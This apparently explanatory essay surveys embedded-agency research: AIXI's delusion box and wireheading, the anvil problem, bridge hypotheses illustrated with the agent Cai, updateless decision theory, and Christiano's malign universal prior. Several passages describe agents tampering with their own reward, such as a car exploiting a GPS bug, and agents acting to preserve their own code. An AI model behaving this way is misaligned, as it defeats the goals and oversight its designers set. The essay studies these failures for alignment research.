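Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, except that it can still think clearly. It can fake its reward and leave its other observations unchanged, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to block out their real observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments about the agents that use the delusion box are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of "theorems" and "proofs".

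None of this requires a projector hypothesis. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent now perceives the program that will choose its next action, and its plans allow for that program to change. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code, so the agent isn't fully part of the world, but it can foresee damage to its own reasoning.

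The reward-seeker uses the delusion box anyway. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only possible damage turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to 0. If the reward-seeker knows its environment, it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code unchanged, because it must avoid that damage to go on deluding itself.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving because it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. The car might know that it is a physical object on a road ten miles from its destination, but that knowledge won't make it drive if its only goal is to get that GPS reading.

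A Cartesian agent can care about things outside itself. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue saw no reason why an agent inspired by Solomonoff should have preferences only about its sensory channel rather than about its model of the world. Another commenter mentioned that Alex Mennen had described a version of AIXI with preferences of this kind. The agent could score the state of the workshop that a program simulates instead of the numbers the program prints. A robot that wanted a clean floor would then gain nothing by faking a picture of one, because the floor in its model would still be dirty.

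Hibbard's own proposal is of this kind. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends it against the objection that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it argues, may shoot himself in the head while drying his hair, so a bad model causes serious failures that are much simpler than self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps the reward but treats it as a report about a true utility function over states of the world, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's own actions may have distorted this report. If the agent rewires its reward sensor to always show 1, the report no longer carries any information about the true utility function.

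These proposals require a utility function that gives a sensible value to the state of an arbitrary program, and one commenter asked how anyone would write one. Two programs might represent a floor with very different patterns of bits, for example. But this is a problem of specifying preferences, and an embedded agent with preferences about the world would face it too.

The defenders are right that reward-seeking and the projector form are separate faults. Xia says this in the dialogue, and Rob B calls AIXI's solipsism the "straw version" of a more general deficit. An agent can have preferences only about situations that its hypotheses can describe. A Cartesian robot could want the chips in the steel case to stay intact, as it might want a vase to, but it could not want this on the grounds that its own reasoning depends on them.

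### Why a model of the hardware is not enough

Suppose the workshop robot approximates AIXI, and a scanner shows that one of its memory chips is failing. The robot can predict the chip's readings perfectly. It has 100 cycles left and earns a reward of 1 for each cycle it spends sweeping. Replacing the chip takes one cycle, so the robot would earn 99 if it made the repair. Without the repair, it will soon forget where it keeps the broom and earn only 50.

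AIXI plans as if an undamaged AIXI will make every later choice, so it leaves out this loss. It therefore values sweeping straight away at 100 and the repair at 99. The scanner's readings don't help, because they change only what the robot expects to see.

The robot might replace the chip for another reason. One commenter imagined AIXI finding a large computer, which he called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could guess that its commands reach the world only through BRAIN, test the guess with some trivial change, and then take care of the machine. Bensinger found this reasonable, but he thought AIXI would always see BRAIN as just a tool, like a shovel or a discarded laptop. The commenter replied that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over the world if BRAIN broke, which seemed to him reason enough for it to be careful with the machine.

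A robot that regards its processor as a tool probably has reason enough to keep hammers away from it, so this objection succeeds against the crudest version of the anvil problem. A failing memory chip is a harder case. The robot may expect the processor to start garbling its commands, but it also expects to notice this, remember what it meant to do and correct for it. To do that, it would need the memories stored on the failing chip.

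Upgrades pose an even harder problem. The commenter hoped that AIXI would recognize that better hardware could bring BRAIN's outputs closer to those of an ideal reasoner. But AIXI plans as though its later choices were already ideal, so it is unclear what improvement it would expect from an upgrade.

Someone who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter summarized his position in the comments, cautioning that the summary was rough. According to the summary, an agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and read what it has written, so it will form a model of its hardware and the problem will not matter in practice. The summary makes an exception, "perhaps", for the part that produces and stores the agent's actions, which in the workshop is inside the steel case.

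Rob B concludes from the failure of self-improvement that even the best Cartesian agents would never set off an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. He thinks they or their programmers would first have to remove the Cartesian design. He adds that if AIXI ran on an immortal hypercomputer and built ordinary AIs to work in the world, it would soon learn not to make them Cartesian. He therefore concedes that AIXI could recognize the defect in the machines it built.

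### Training AIXI to be careful

Xia's other proposals try to make AIXI behave correctly without changing what it can believe. The simplest is graded punishment. Hutter suggests having a human watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does well, and Xia would have that human lower its rewards a little as it starts to lift an anvil or moves toward a volcano.

This could work for an AI that never needs to go near a volcano. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge of cliffs, where a single wrong movement can destroy it. Punishment also works badly for damage to memory, because the robot may forget the punishment. Xia proposes punishing AIXI for coming close to such damage and trusting it to generalize. Solomonoff predictors generalize extremely well, so after being punished for coming near eight deadly things, AIXI should expect punishment near a ninth.

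Rob B agrees that AIXI will generalize, but thinks it will learn to predict what its programmers consider deadly rather than what is deadly, so it won't avoid dangers they overlook. It will also notice that a human hand moves toward the button before each punishment, and it will reasonably suspect that the cliff is harmless when nobody is around. When it tests this, nobody will punish it, but the cliff will still be deadly.

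A few small, temporary punishments also don't teach AIXI to avoid a permanent loss, and if it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, it may jump to find out. Infinite punishments would be worse, because even a tiny probability of one would outweigh every other consideration. A finite punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI does.

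Xia also proposes a long phase of supervised learning. Engineers would make many barely safe changes to AIXI's hardware, such as sticking a magnet to fuse 32 so that it sees its right arm slow down. Eventually it would have a correct model of its own machinery, and they could stop supervising it. They could also use this phase to reward it for upgrades. Rob B objects that it would learn which changes make people press the reward button, without understanding that an upgrade alters its later choices. The training also has to leave out the changes that matter most here, those that would stop AIXI from learning.

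The remaining proposals edit AIXI's hypotheses to make it behave as if it feared death. One is to delete every program in which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. Rob B can't see how to specify this without listing every sequence of webcam pixels that might come just before a fatal accident. Another is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if anything destroys its body. Rob B replies that a false belief on this scale would affect AIXI's other beliefs. If hell is so frightening that AIXI never tests the belief, the fear may keep it away from many harmless things. If AIXI does investigate, it may conclude that some humans once put it in an unpleasant room, and see no connection between that room and anvils.

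A commenter asked why any of this had to be perfect, since pain is an imperfect warning system and still keeps most people from doing suicidally stupid things. The commenter added that an AI running on a large bank of servers would survive the loss of its robot body, and that an AIXI that did destroy itself would only be a waste of money. This objection seems right for a robot with familiar work and familiar dangers, which may need only punishment. Bensinger replied that he cared about why the AI makes mistakes as well as how often. More data will correct mistakes that come from ignorance but may never correct those that come from a bad prior.

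### Children, twins and the embedded reasoner inside AIXI

People aren't born with a correct understanding of themselves. One parent wrote in the comments that his children would have been maimed or killed by now by this kind of mistake if nobody had watched over them. Others pointed out that believers in an afterlife still wear helmets and go to the hospital. If people can start as dualists and learn to act sensibly, perhaps AIXI can too.

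Bensinger accepted the test this implies, writing that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one. But the analogy by itself doesn't show that AIXI would do so. Children revise their idea of what they are as they grow up, whereas AIXI's definition permanently fixes how it relates to its inputs. The believers in helmets are better evidence for Xia's more modest claim that sensible behavior doesn't always need a correct theory.

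A more specific proposal lets two identical AIXI-type agents study themselves with cameras and mirrors, then puts them in a room together. The reply was that the survivor still receives input after its twin is destroyed, only with something new in it, and that a full model of AIXItl is too big for AIXItl to consider. A stronger version added jacks that let several copies of AIXItl read one another's observations and rewards. If someone drops an anvil on one copy, the others read garbage from its jack. A survivor might then reason that the same kind of program explains both its twin's data and its own, so an anvil would turn its own data to garbage too. The survivor doesn't need to foresee death, because expecting garbage and poor rewards would be enough to keep it away from anvils, provided that the program linking it to its twin is short enough to have some weight in its predictions.

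Another commenter imagined a single AIXI agent running on linked machines in several cities. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It can learn from each loss and apply the lesson to the last machine. Someone objected that seeing nothing from New York would give the agent no reason to care, and the commenter replied that even an embedded reasoner would have no reason to care if the loss didn't hinder its goals. The commenter's argument succeeds for damage that happens in stages and leaves the agent able to learn after each one. The commenter limited it in the same way, and allowed that cutting the cables between the machines might still confuse the agent.

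The last objection is that AIXI can already use any embedded reasoner that can be written as a computer program, because its hypotheses by definition include every computable environment. A large enough AIXItl, for example, contains a copy of Rob B thinking about AIXItl. Xia adds that if an embedded reasoner predicts better, its weight will grow until AIXI follows its predictions.

Rob B grants that the program exists but doubts that AIXI would rely on it, because the program has to gain weight by predicting the robot's percepts better than its rivals do. He argues that for every program that correctly models how a hammer blow affects the robot's reasoning, a simpler one reproduces the same record so far but predicts something unphysical about the blow. Whether the rival is simpler is the same unsettled question as before. If it is, AIXI would favor it, because no event the robot has already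 survived can distinguish the two programs.

Solomonoff's bound on total error doesn't solve this problem for Xia. If the embedded reasoner takes 1,000 bits and is always right, the bound still allows Solomonoff's method up to 1,000 bad predictions. That is an excellent record for a predictor that can survive its mistakes, but a robot may be destroyed the first time it is wrong about a hammer. The objection refutes the claim that AIXI lacks the relevant physics, but it doesn't show that AIXI will use that physics in time.

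Xia finally asks what Rob B would put in place of Solomonoff induction, since "Let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". Rob B proposes bridge hypotheses but admits the idea is still informal. Xia suspects it may have worse flaws that nobody can see yet, and adds that if it is impossible to do better than AIXI, then AIXI's flaw isn't much of a flaw. Rob B thinks something better is possible because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads.

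## Hypotheses with a physical world and a link to experience, 2014

The bridge hypotheses that Rob B offers Xia are part of a proposal that splits every hypothesis into a description of a physical world, with its contents and laws, and a bridge that links physical states in that world to the agent's experiences. The agent can doubt and revise both parts as data come in. The proposal came out of a Facebook discussion in which Yudkowsky explained his thoughts on the problem and answered questions for several hours. Bensinger then turned the discussion into a series of posts.

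"Experience" here means any data that lead the agent to update its beliefs. A reading of how much memory the workshop robot's processor is using would count, because it is evidence that the universe contains a robot with at least that much memory.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger described a problem but had no finished formalism for it. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) defined naturalized induction as the project of replacing Cartesian approaches to learning with physicalist ones. Nobody had written a program that did this, and he thought it was still an open question how bridge hypotheses should work even in principle.

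### Cai and the three colors

Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees four patches of color at a time. Each patch is cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next four.

Cai starts by assuming that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change from moment to moment under fixed local laws. The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, gray or black. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the center. Tiles don't affect their diagonal neighbors, so only the tiles to the south, west, north and east can act on Cai directly. It guesses that its four patches correspond to those four tiles, in that order. It can only infer what is in the corners.

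Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow, and gray tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated:

- A gray tile and a white tile next to each other exchange shades. But a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

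Under Hypothesis B's only law, neighboring gray and white tiles exchange shades. If a gray tile has two white neighbors, both of them turn gray. Hypothesis B's bridge is more complicated than Hypothesis A's. The colors match the shades in the same way, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

Under both hypotheses, Cai and the bottom row of tiles stay black. The other five tiles form an arch, and the table lists them in order from the west tile up to the northwest corner, across the top and down to the east tile. The table's last row is the result of applying each hypothesis's laws to the row above.

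| Moment | Colors | Arch under Hypothesis A | Arch under Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white, white, gray | white, white, white, white, gray |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white, white, gray, white | white, white, white, gray, white |
| 3 | CYCM | white, white, black, white, gray | white, white, gray, white, gray |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white, white, gray, white | white, gray, white, gray, white |
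| 5 (predicted) | CYCM under A, CMCM under B | white, white, black, white, gray | gray, white, gray, white, gray |

The two hypotheses differ in how they explain moment 3, when the northern patch turns cyan. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile really turned black, so the physics needs one rule to blacken it and another to whiten it again a moment later. The second rule would also whiten Cai, which sits between two white tiles at moments 2 and 4, so the physics also needs the exception about a third white tile. Under Hypothesis B, the northern tile turned gray in the ordinary way, and Cai misperceived it.

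At moment 4, Hypotheses A and B already differ about the northwest corner, which Cai cannot see. At moment 5, they differ about what Cai will see. A yellow second patch would rule out Hypothesis B, and a magenta one would rule out Hypothesis A. Until then, both fit everything Cai has seen, so its preference between them depends on its prior.

### The price of a bridge

Bensinger gave no formula for this prior. One way to write the trade-off, modeled on Solomonoff's prior, is to give each pair of a world w and a bridge b a weight that shrinks with the length of both:

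$$P(w,b)\;\propto\;2^{-\left(\ell(w)\,+\,\lambda\,\ell(b)\right)}$$

Here ℓ is length in bits, and w includes the laws of the world and its starting state. The number λ is the weight of a bridge's complexity relative to a world's complexity.

Suppose the world in Hypothesis A takes 60 bits and its bridge takes 10, while the world in Hypothesis B takes 30 and its bridge takes 25. If λ is 1, the totals are 70 and 55, and Cai favors Hypothesis B by $2^{15}$ to 1, or about 33,000 to 1. If λ is 3, the totals are 90 and 105, and Cai favors Hypothesis A by the same odds. If λ is 2, Cai has no preference. Cai's confidence about the unseen corner therefore depends on a number its designers chose before it saw any colors. In a follow-up post, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because such penalties might be set wrongly.

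If bridges carry almost no complexity penalty, an agent can justify believing in absurd worlds. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. The workshop robot could link one atom to its first picture of the falling hammer, another to its second, and so on through all 13. The physics would be very simple, but it would contain no hammer and would be useless for prediction, because the robot could link the next atom to any picture.

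If the agent penalizes complex bridges too heavily, it will model the world as having the same form as its own sensations. The simplest bridge is a rule that whatever exists is experienced exactly as it is. With that rule, the robot would conclude that the universe is a series of flat rectangles of colored dots, with 30 rectangles a second. A hammer would be a gray patch that slides down the rectangles, with no far side and no weight.

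Setting λ to 1 is a compromise that handles the apricot case. If each picture takes a million bits, a bridge that lists 13 of them takes 13 million, and the robot can probably describe a workshop, a lens and a cable in far fewer. But with λ at 1, a world and a bridge together closely resemble a single program that computes the world and then prints what the agent will sense, and Solomonoff induction already covers such programs.

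A commenter on Bensinger's opening post argued that AIXI can find a program that computes S(t), the state of the universe at time t, along with a function f that locates the machine running AIXI and reads its input bits. The commenter called f AIXI's own phenomenological bridge and noted that nobody had to add it by hand. If the machine no longer exists at time t, AIXI can still compute S(t), but f has nothing to read, so AIXI has to use some other model of its inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with everything in the comment except its last sentence, which compared AIXI's mistakes with human ones.

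Splitting a hypothesis into a physical world and a bridge to experience doesn't by itself make an agent embedded. The bridge must also be able to link some physical states to the absence of any experience, as Bensinger said in a comment. For an agent that can die or lose consciousness, a complete bridge hypothesis should include the conditions under which there are no data.

Including a physical world in each hypothesis also raises a problem, because the designers have to decide what counts as a world. Bensinger pointed out that programmers at the start of the twentieth century might have limited an AI to hypotheses about arrangements of atoms, and it could then never have learned what atoms are made of. One commenter worried that an AI limited to known physics couldn't consider that the universe might be a simulation run from a universe with quite different laws, and wanted the AI to be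 generally open to other accounts of what the world is made of. Bensinger doubted that anyone could formalize this openness, because the designers would at some point have to limit what the AI could consider and treat everything else as nonsense.

### Why the agent has to learn its bridge

Designers could avoid some of this by giving the agent a bridge axiom, a fixed link between physical states and experiences that it never doubts. AIXI's fixed rule about what it senses is an example. Bensinger objects that designers aren't certain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, so they can't give the AI that certainty just by preventing it from doubting the link. A fixed bridge would also go out of date whenever someone changed the AI's hardware.

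People had to learn which part of the physical world does their thinking. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood. Later investigators opened the heads of people who looked like them, examined the brain under a microscope, found a mesh of connected cells, and concluded that a similar mesh in their own heads did their thinking. Every step relied on ordinary evidence, including evidence that microscopes show small things accurately.

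### The same grid with two different agents in it

Hypotheses A and B both include a bridge and a tile that stands for Cai, but Cai can hold either hypothesis and still be Cartesian. The single black tile in the center has no room for Cai's memory or calculations, so either Cai's reasoning happens outside the grid or the grid is far more complicated than Cai believes.

A Cartesian Cai treats the grid as the machine Bensinger called Everett, which affects the agent only by sending it bits. The tiles are the contents of Everett's work tape, and the laws of the grid are Everett's program. Each color reaches Cai as two bits, with 01 for cyan, 10 for magenta and 11 for yellow. Cai can know every law of the grid and predict every color correctly, but none of its hypotheses are about the tiles that make those predictions.

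Bensinger then enlarges the grid to nine by nine and makes Cai the block of nine tiles in the middle. Much finer patterns inside each tile carry out Cai's computations. The tile on the left of the block is a sensor and the tile on the right is a motor. Other tiles hold Cai's beliefs and its goal of turning as much of the grid gray as possible.

Suppose both versions of Cai live in this grid, with the same tiles and laws. The naturalized Cai has hypotheses in which its sensor, motor, goals and reasoning are made of tiles, while the Cartesian Cai has hypotheses only about which colors will follow which actions. The two can expect different things when something happens to the block.

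| Change to the block | What Cartesian Cai can expect | What naturalized Cai can expect |
|---|---|---|
| An anvil crushes the sensor | Some further sequence of colors | No more colors, and decisions that fit the grid less and less well |
| The motor breaks | New colors in response to its usual commands | Decisions that move nothing until something repairs the motor |
| A pill alters the tiles that hold its goal | More choices in favor of gray tiles | Choices in favor of something else, and so fewer gray tiles |
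| An upgrade replaces its colors with smells | Nothing it can describe, because its hypotheses contain only colors | The same surroundings, which it now knows by smell |
| The whole block turns to dust | Some further sequence of colors | An end to its reasoning |

The naturalized Cai can work out from this what to protect. It wants gray tiles, and it believes that its actions depend on its perceptions, which depend on the left tile. If that tile fails, it will act on beliefs that no longer match the grid, and there will be fewer gray tiles. It therefore has a reason to protect the sensor, although nobody programmed it to value sensors. The same reasoning applies to the motor, the goal tiles and its own prior. The programmers of the Cartesian Cai would have to foresee each danger and train Cai to avoid whatever colors tend to come before that danger.

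A Cartesian Cai could also want gray tiles, since an agent can have preferences about the world its programs simulate. Bensinger accepted this but worried about how such an agent would understand its own camera. Tampering with the camera only changes the agent's input, but the agent might think it was directly editing reality and create billions of imaginary gray tiles, believing they were real.

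The naturalized Cai doesn't need a complete model of itself for any of this. Knowing that the left tile is a sensor is enough to make Cai protect it. Bensinger thought a complete model was impossible, because it would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another, without end. A commenter objected that a quine, a program that prints its own source code, represents itself exactly. Others answered that a quine leaves out the contents of the machine's memory and the voltages in its chips. Yudkowsky said an agent might be able to represent everything about itself, including the representation, but he thought an agent with limited computing power shouldn't try.

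The commenter V_V disputed how much the two versions differ. V_V argued that an ordinary agent of Hutter's type can also foresee an anvil, if "destroys me" means that the world enters a state in which the agent can never again gain reward or reach its goals. A clever enough agent that survives long enough to learn will build a model of itself whenever this improves its predictions.

Bensinger agreed, and said that if some crude fix made the agent's false picture of itself harmless, nobody would need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He doubted that one fix would be enough, because an agent has to know much more about its hardware than when it will die. The table partly supports his doubt. V_V's translation works for the dust, where the agent loses everything at once, but not for the pill, after which the agent can still gain reward and reach goals, though different ones.

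Yudkowsky blamed Solomonoff induction itself, which he said would not work as a conceptual foundation. He still thought highly of Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two theorists of ideal learning machines who had built on it. In his view, they had come quite close to describing how to build a clean embedded AI with unlimited computing power. The remaining gap mattered to him because an AI that modifies itself relies on its own model of how it works. Without a sound model, it would change itself haphazardly, with no stable properties that anyone could specify.

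### Whether an agent can do without bridges

A permanent division between an agent's sensations and its physical world looks like the dualism that bridges are supposed to remove. If the robot is purely physical and comes to understand itself completely, perhaps it should be able to discard its bridge and keep only the physics.

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* argues that an agent needs bridge hypotheses because data and beliefs have different functions. Data cause updates, and beliefs are what the agent updates. Cai would see colors but expect nothing if it had no beliefs, and its beliefs would never change if it had no data. If it had both but no bridge, it would collect color data it couldn't use, because nothing would connect a patch of magenta to a gray tile. Bensinger adds that just as having a single Earth doesn't make one leg the best number for walking, having a single physical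 universe doesn't require a single kind of representation.

Confusing different kinds of things causes its own mistakes. In 1976, a story-writing program called TALE-SPIN wrote a story in which Henry Ant slips into a river near his friend Bill Bird, and gravity drowns. The program represented falling as gravity moving a character, so it put gravity in the river along with Henry. Bill could rescue Henry, but gravity drowned because it had no friends and couldn't swim. An agent that treated its colors and its tiles as the same kind of thing might make similar errors about itself.

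Bridges can become very short, though. Bensinger imagines an AI that converts its visual field into 1s and 0s, then examines its own transistors under a microscope and finds that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. To complete the bridge, the AI only has to determine whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0. It can't do this with the microscope unless it assumes something about how what it sees relates to what is there.

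One commenter thought this confused a convenient way of writing hypotheses, as a world plus a bridge, with a logical requirement. Cai could write Hypothesis A or Hypothesis B as a computer program that computes the next colors from the earlier ones, with no separate bridge. The program would give the same predictions as the original hypothesis in every situation. There would be no mismatch between tiles and colors, because the program would mention only colors. On this view, people think in terms of a world and a bridge because human brains have special machinery for modeling objects, and Cai might do so only because a programmer built it that way.

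The commenter is right that two programs that always print the same colors predict equally well, whatever goes on inside them. But Cai also uses its hypotheses to pursue its goal, which is for the grid to contain gray tiles, including tiles it will never see. A program that computes only colors has no gray tiles to count and no sensor to protect. A commenter on the follow-up post described the opposite extreme, an agent that knows only about the world and records each perception as a change in its model of the world. Such an agent would have tiles to count, but it would still need a rule for deciding which change to make when it saw magenta.

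### Wei Dai, Yudkowsky and the extra sensor

The only framework Bensinger knew of that might avoid bridges altogether was updateless decision theory, proposed by the researcher Wei Dai, and he admitted that he didn't understand it well enough to judge. An updateless agent considers every possible rule for turning inputs into outputs, works out what would happen across all the worlds it cares about if it followed each rule, and picks the best one. Then it looks up its actual input and does what the rule prescribes, without using its data to revise its beliefs about which world it is in. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls this a particularly bold way of removing bridges, because it removes updatable hypotheses as well.

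When the idea first came up in the comments, Yudkowsky thought it sounded Cartesian, with the world already divided into an environment and a program with fixed inputs and outputs. Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked on the theory, disagreed. He explained that the agent has a description of a whole world, such as a cellular automaton containing a computer that runs the agent's program, but the description doesn't mark where the agent is. The agent also has a copy of its own source code, and it tries to prove statements of the form "if this program turns inputs into outputs in such a way, then the world develops in such a way".

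Cai might prove, for example, that if its program answers CYYY by pushing to the right, the grid will contain 12 gray tiles ten moments later. To prove this, Cai has to find where in the grid the tiles carry out its program, so it discovers its own hardware and nobody has to supply a bridge. Wei Dai endorsed this explanation.

Wei Dai later pressed the point on Bensinger, asking whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time writing up a problem that others had already solved. He argued that mathematical facts have consequences for physical objects. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, for which $a^n + b^n = c^n$. The output of a given decision procedure is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences for any physical object that carries out the procedure. An agent may be unsure which objects those are,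 but it faces the same kind of uncertainty about whether a certain computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat. Any generally intelligent machine has to handle that uncertainty anyway.

Another commenter described how such an agent would evaluate dropping an anvil on its processor. Its preferences are about the world and don't come through a reward channel. It would predict that much less of the world would depend on its program's output after the anvil fell. Unless its preferences were very strange, it would rate that outcome as poor. By the same reasoning, it would value a faster copy of itself, because more of the world would then depend on its output.

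Yudkowsky replied that the theory might well be one aspect of a bridge but was not a full solution. The version he knew how to write as an equation still chose among maps from sensory inputs to actions, and it relied on a module, which nobody had built, to work out all the logical consequences of a choice. It left open which universes to consider, how probable each one was, and how to recognize one's own computation inside a universe. It also left open how to reason about a hammer without simulating its atoms, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself.

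Wei Dai agreed that the prior over universes was unsolved. He thought some of the rest might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent hasn't worked out. In his view, reducing one problem to another that researchers have to solve anyway counts as solving the first. Yudkowsky said he didn't use "solved" that way. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or researchers learn something new about the old one from it.

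They also disagreed about the senses. Wei Dai didn't see why an agent needed to handle cases without a fixed sensory boundary, since a preprocessor could convert any sensor data into some digital format and the agent could apply its chosen rule to the result. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone added a new sensor. The agent's rule assigns actions to the old kinds of input, so someone has to work out how to extend it.

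If engineers fitted the workshop robot with a microphone, bridge hypotheses would let it notice that certain bits in its memory had begun to change, guess that they track vibrations in the air, and test the guess by dropping a spanner. Yudkowsky found it natural for an AI to treat any event in its memory as an observation.

An updateless robot might handle the microphone's input if its preprocessor passed the new bits along, because a rule can cover every possible string of bits, including strings that no sensor has yet produced. The robot would choose its response to sound by working out what a microphone would send in each world. A change to the preprocessor or to the program that applies the rule is harder to handle, because the robot would no longer run the procedure whose consequences it worked out.

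Yudkowsky suggested treating the altered robot as a successor that the original robot decides to build. This raises another unsolved problem, how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that act only on proof, because it implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky thought the updateless approach might still work for the problem of new sensors, provided that building updateless successors raised no further difficulties, which he called "a big assumption".

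## Which kind of hypothesis a preference for simplicity favours, 2016–2026

In Cai's prior, the designers had to choose λ, which set the penalty for a bridge. Solomonoff induction has no such setting. A program that computes a world must also contain instructions for picking out the part of that world to print as data, and those instructions count toward its length like the rest of the program. A strange world whose data are easy to find can therefore get more weight than an ordinary world that needs long instructions.

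Every program in Solomonoff's prior works like a projector, because all it does is output data. But the programs can describe different worlds. One may describe an ordinary workshop where the data are whatever reaches a camera, and another may describe a world whose inhabitants deliberately assemble the images and send them. Since 2016, researchers have argued about whether a preference for short programs would lead an agent to believe that such senders exist.

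### The price of finding a camera

In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, points out that physicists call a theory simple when its equations are short, but the equations of quantum field theory don't mention cameras. The laws of physics alone are not a hypothesis for an agent like AIXI, because they don't predict what it will see when it turns its head two degrees to the right. A hypothesis must also include a translation from fields and particles into pixels, which Kosoy considers monstrously complex.

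Wei Dai divided the length of such a hypothesis into three parts, in a comment that Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*:

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start}\mid\text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer}\mid\text{laws, start})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle term is the number of bits needed to specify the starting conditions once the laws are known. The pointer is the set of instructions for finding the data. For the workshop robot, it has to pick out one planet, one building and one memory register, and specify which voltages count as 1s. It also has to rule out everywhere else that data could come from, because Solomonoff's prior doesn't favor data that reach a camera with a computer behind it over data from inside a star or a dust cloud.

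This table uses invented numbers to compare an ordinary workshop with a world whose inhabitants send pictures only to reasoners, because they are interested only in reasoners.

| Part of the program | Bits for the ordinary workshop | Bits for the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 | 430 |
| Singling out data that reach a reasoner | 100 | 0 |
| Finding the place where the senders put their data | 0 | 50 |
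| Specifying which reasoner | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 680 |

The sender's world has longer laws, but its program is 20 bits shorter overall. The robot would therefore favor the sender by $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. As long as both programs print the same pictures, more pictures won't change those odds.

The result is also very sensitive to small changes in these numbers. If the sender's laws took 455 bits instead of 430, its total would be 705, and the robot would favor the ordinary workshop by 32 to 1. Those 25 bits are about three letters of ordinary text, and nobody can estimate the real numbers anywhere near that accurately.

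### A law of nature that depends on the robot's pixels

A short program can also go wrong without any sender. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI has been using a program that computes ordinary physics. A slightly longer program computes the same physics as long as at least one pixel is lit, but changes the fine-structure constant when all of them are black. (This constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force.)

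A scientist would dismiss this at once, because one camera and one towel should not affect the laws of nature. But Kosoy thinks a Cartesian AI would find it quite reasonable. She calls the underlying fault the problem of privilege, meaning that the agent's physics gives its own viewpoint a special place.

The rule adds few bits because the program already contains the pointer. In the table, finding the robot's data in the ordinary workshop takes 300 bits. Checking whether those data are all black and switching to another constant might take only 15 more bits (also an invented number). The odds against the rule would then be $2^{15}$ to 1, or about 33,000 to 1. Filan adds that the new constant might be a simpler number than the old one, which would save some of those 15 bits.

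If the rule has to be part of the laws of physics, it must be written in terms of fields and particles. Those laws have no term for pixels, so the rule must first describe which lump of matter is the camera and what it means for that lump to be dark. This takes the same 300 bits again, so the odds against the rule become $2^{315}$ to 1. A prior that keeps the world and the bridge separate, like Cai's, would give the rule these longer odds, provided that the laws of the world can't refer to the bridge.

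Odds of 33,000 to 1 are less safe than they may sound, because many short conditions on pixels are possible, such as all white, all red or a chessboard, and a law could do many things when one of them occurs. If the towel comes off and the workshop looks normal, the robot can discard the rules that predicted lasting damage. But it can't test a rule until the rule's condition occurs, and if that condition is a close-up of a falling hammer, the hammer may destroy the robot.

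Kosoy also objects that theories of evolution and cosmology make no sense to a Cartesian agent, because they concern events before it had any experiences. That seems too strong, since a program can compute the history of the universe from the beginning and print only the last few years as camera pictures. But the agent would judge that history only by the pictures it predicts, and would give the program no credit for explaining why a robot exists to receive them. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the agent's privileged viewpoint by having the agent start with a description of the whole world and look for its own program running there.

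### Civilizations inside a short program

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the case for the literal sender in a 2016 blog post. He argued that the universal prior (another name for Solomonoff's) may be "malign", meaning that some of its predictions would come from beings who want to influence whoever relies on them. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument. It has four steps:

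1. Some very short programs compute whole universes with simple laws. In some of these universes, life evolves and produces planners with goals of their own.
2. The planners discover that their laws are simple. They conclude that their universe has a noticeable weight in the universal prior, and that someone in another universe may be using that prior to make an important decision.
3. A program that prints data from their universe has to read the data from somewhere in it. The planners work out which places have the shortest descriptions and take control of them.
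4. In those places, they write exactly what the other universe's predictor has observed so far, so the program survives every update. When an important decision comes up, they write something that will push it their way.

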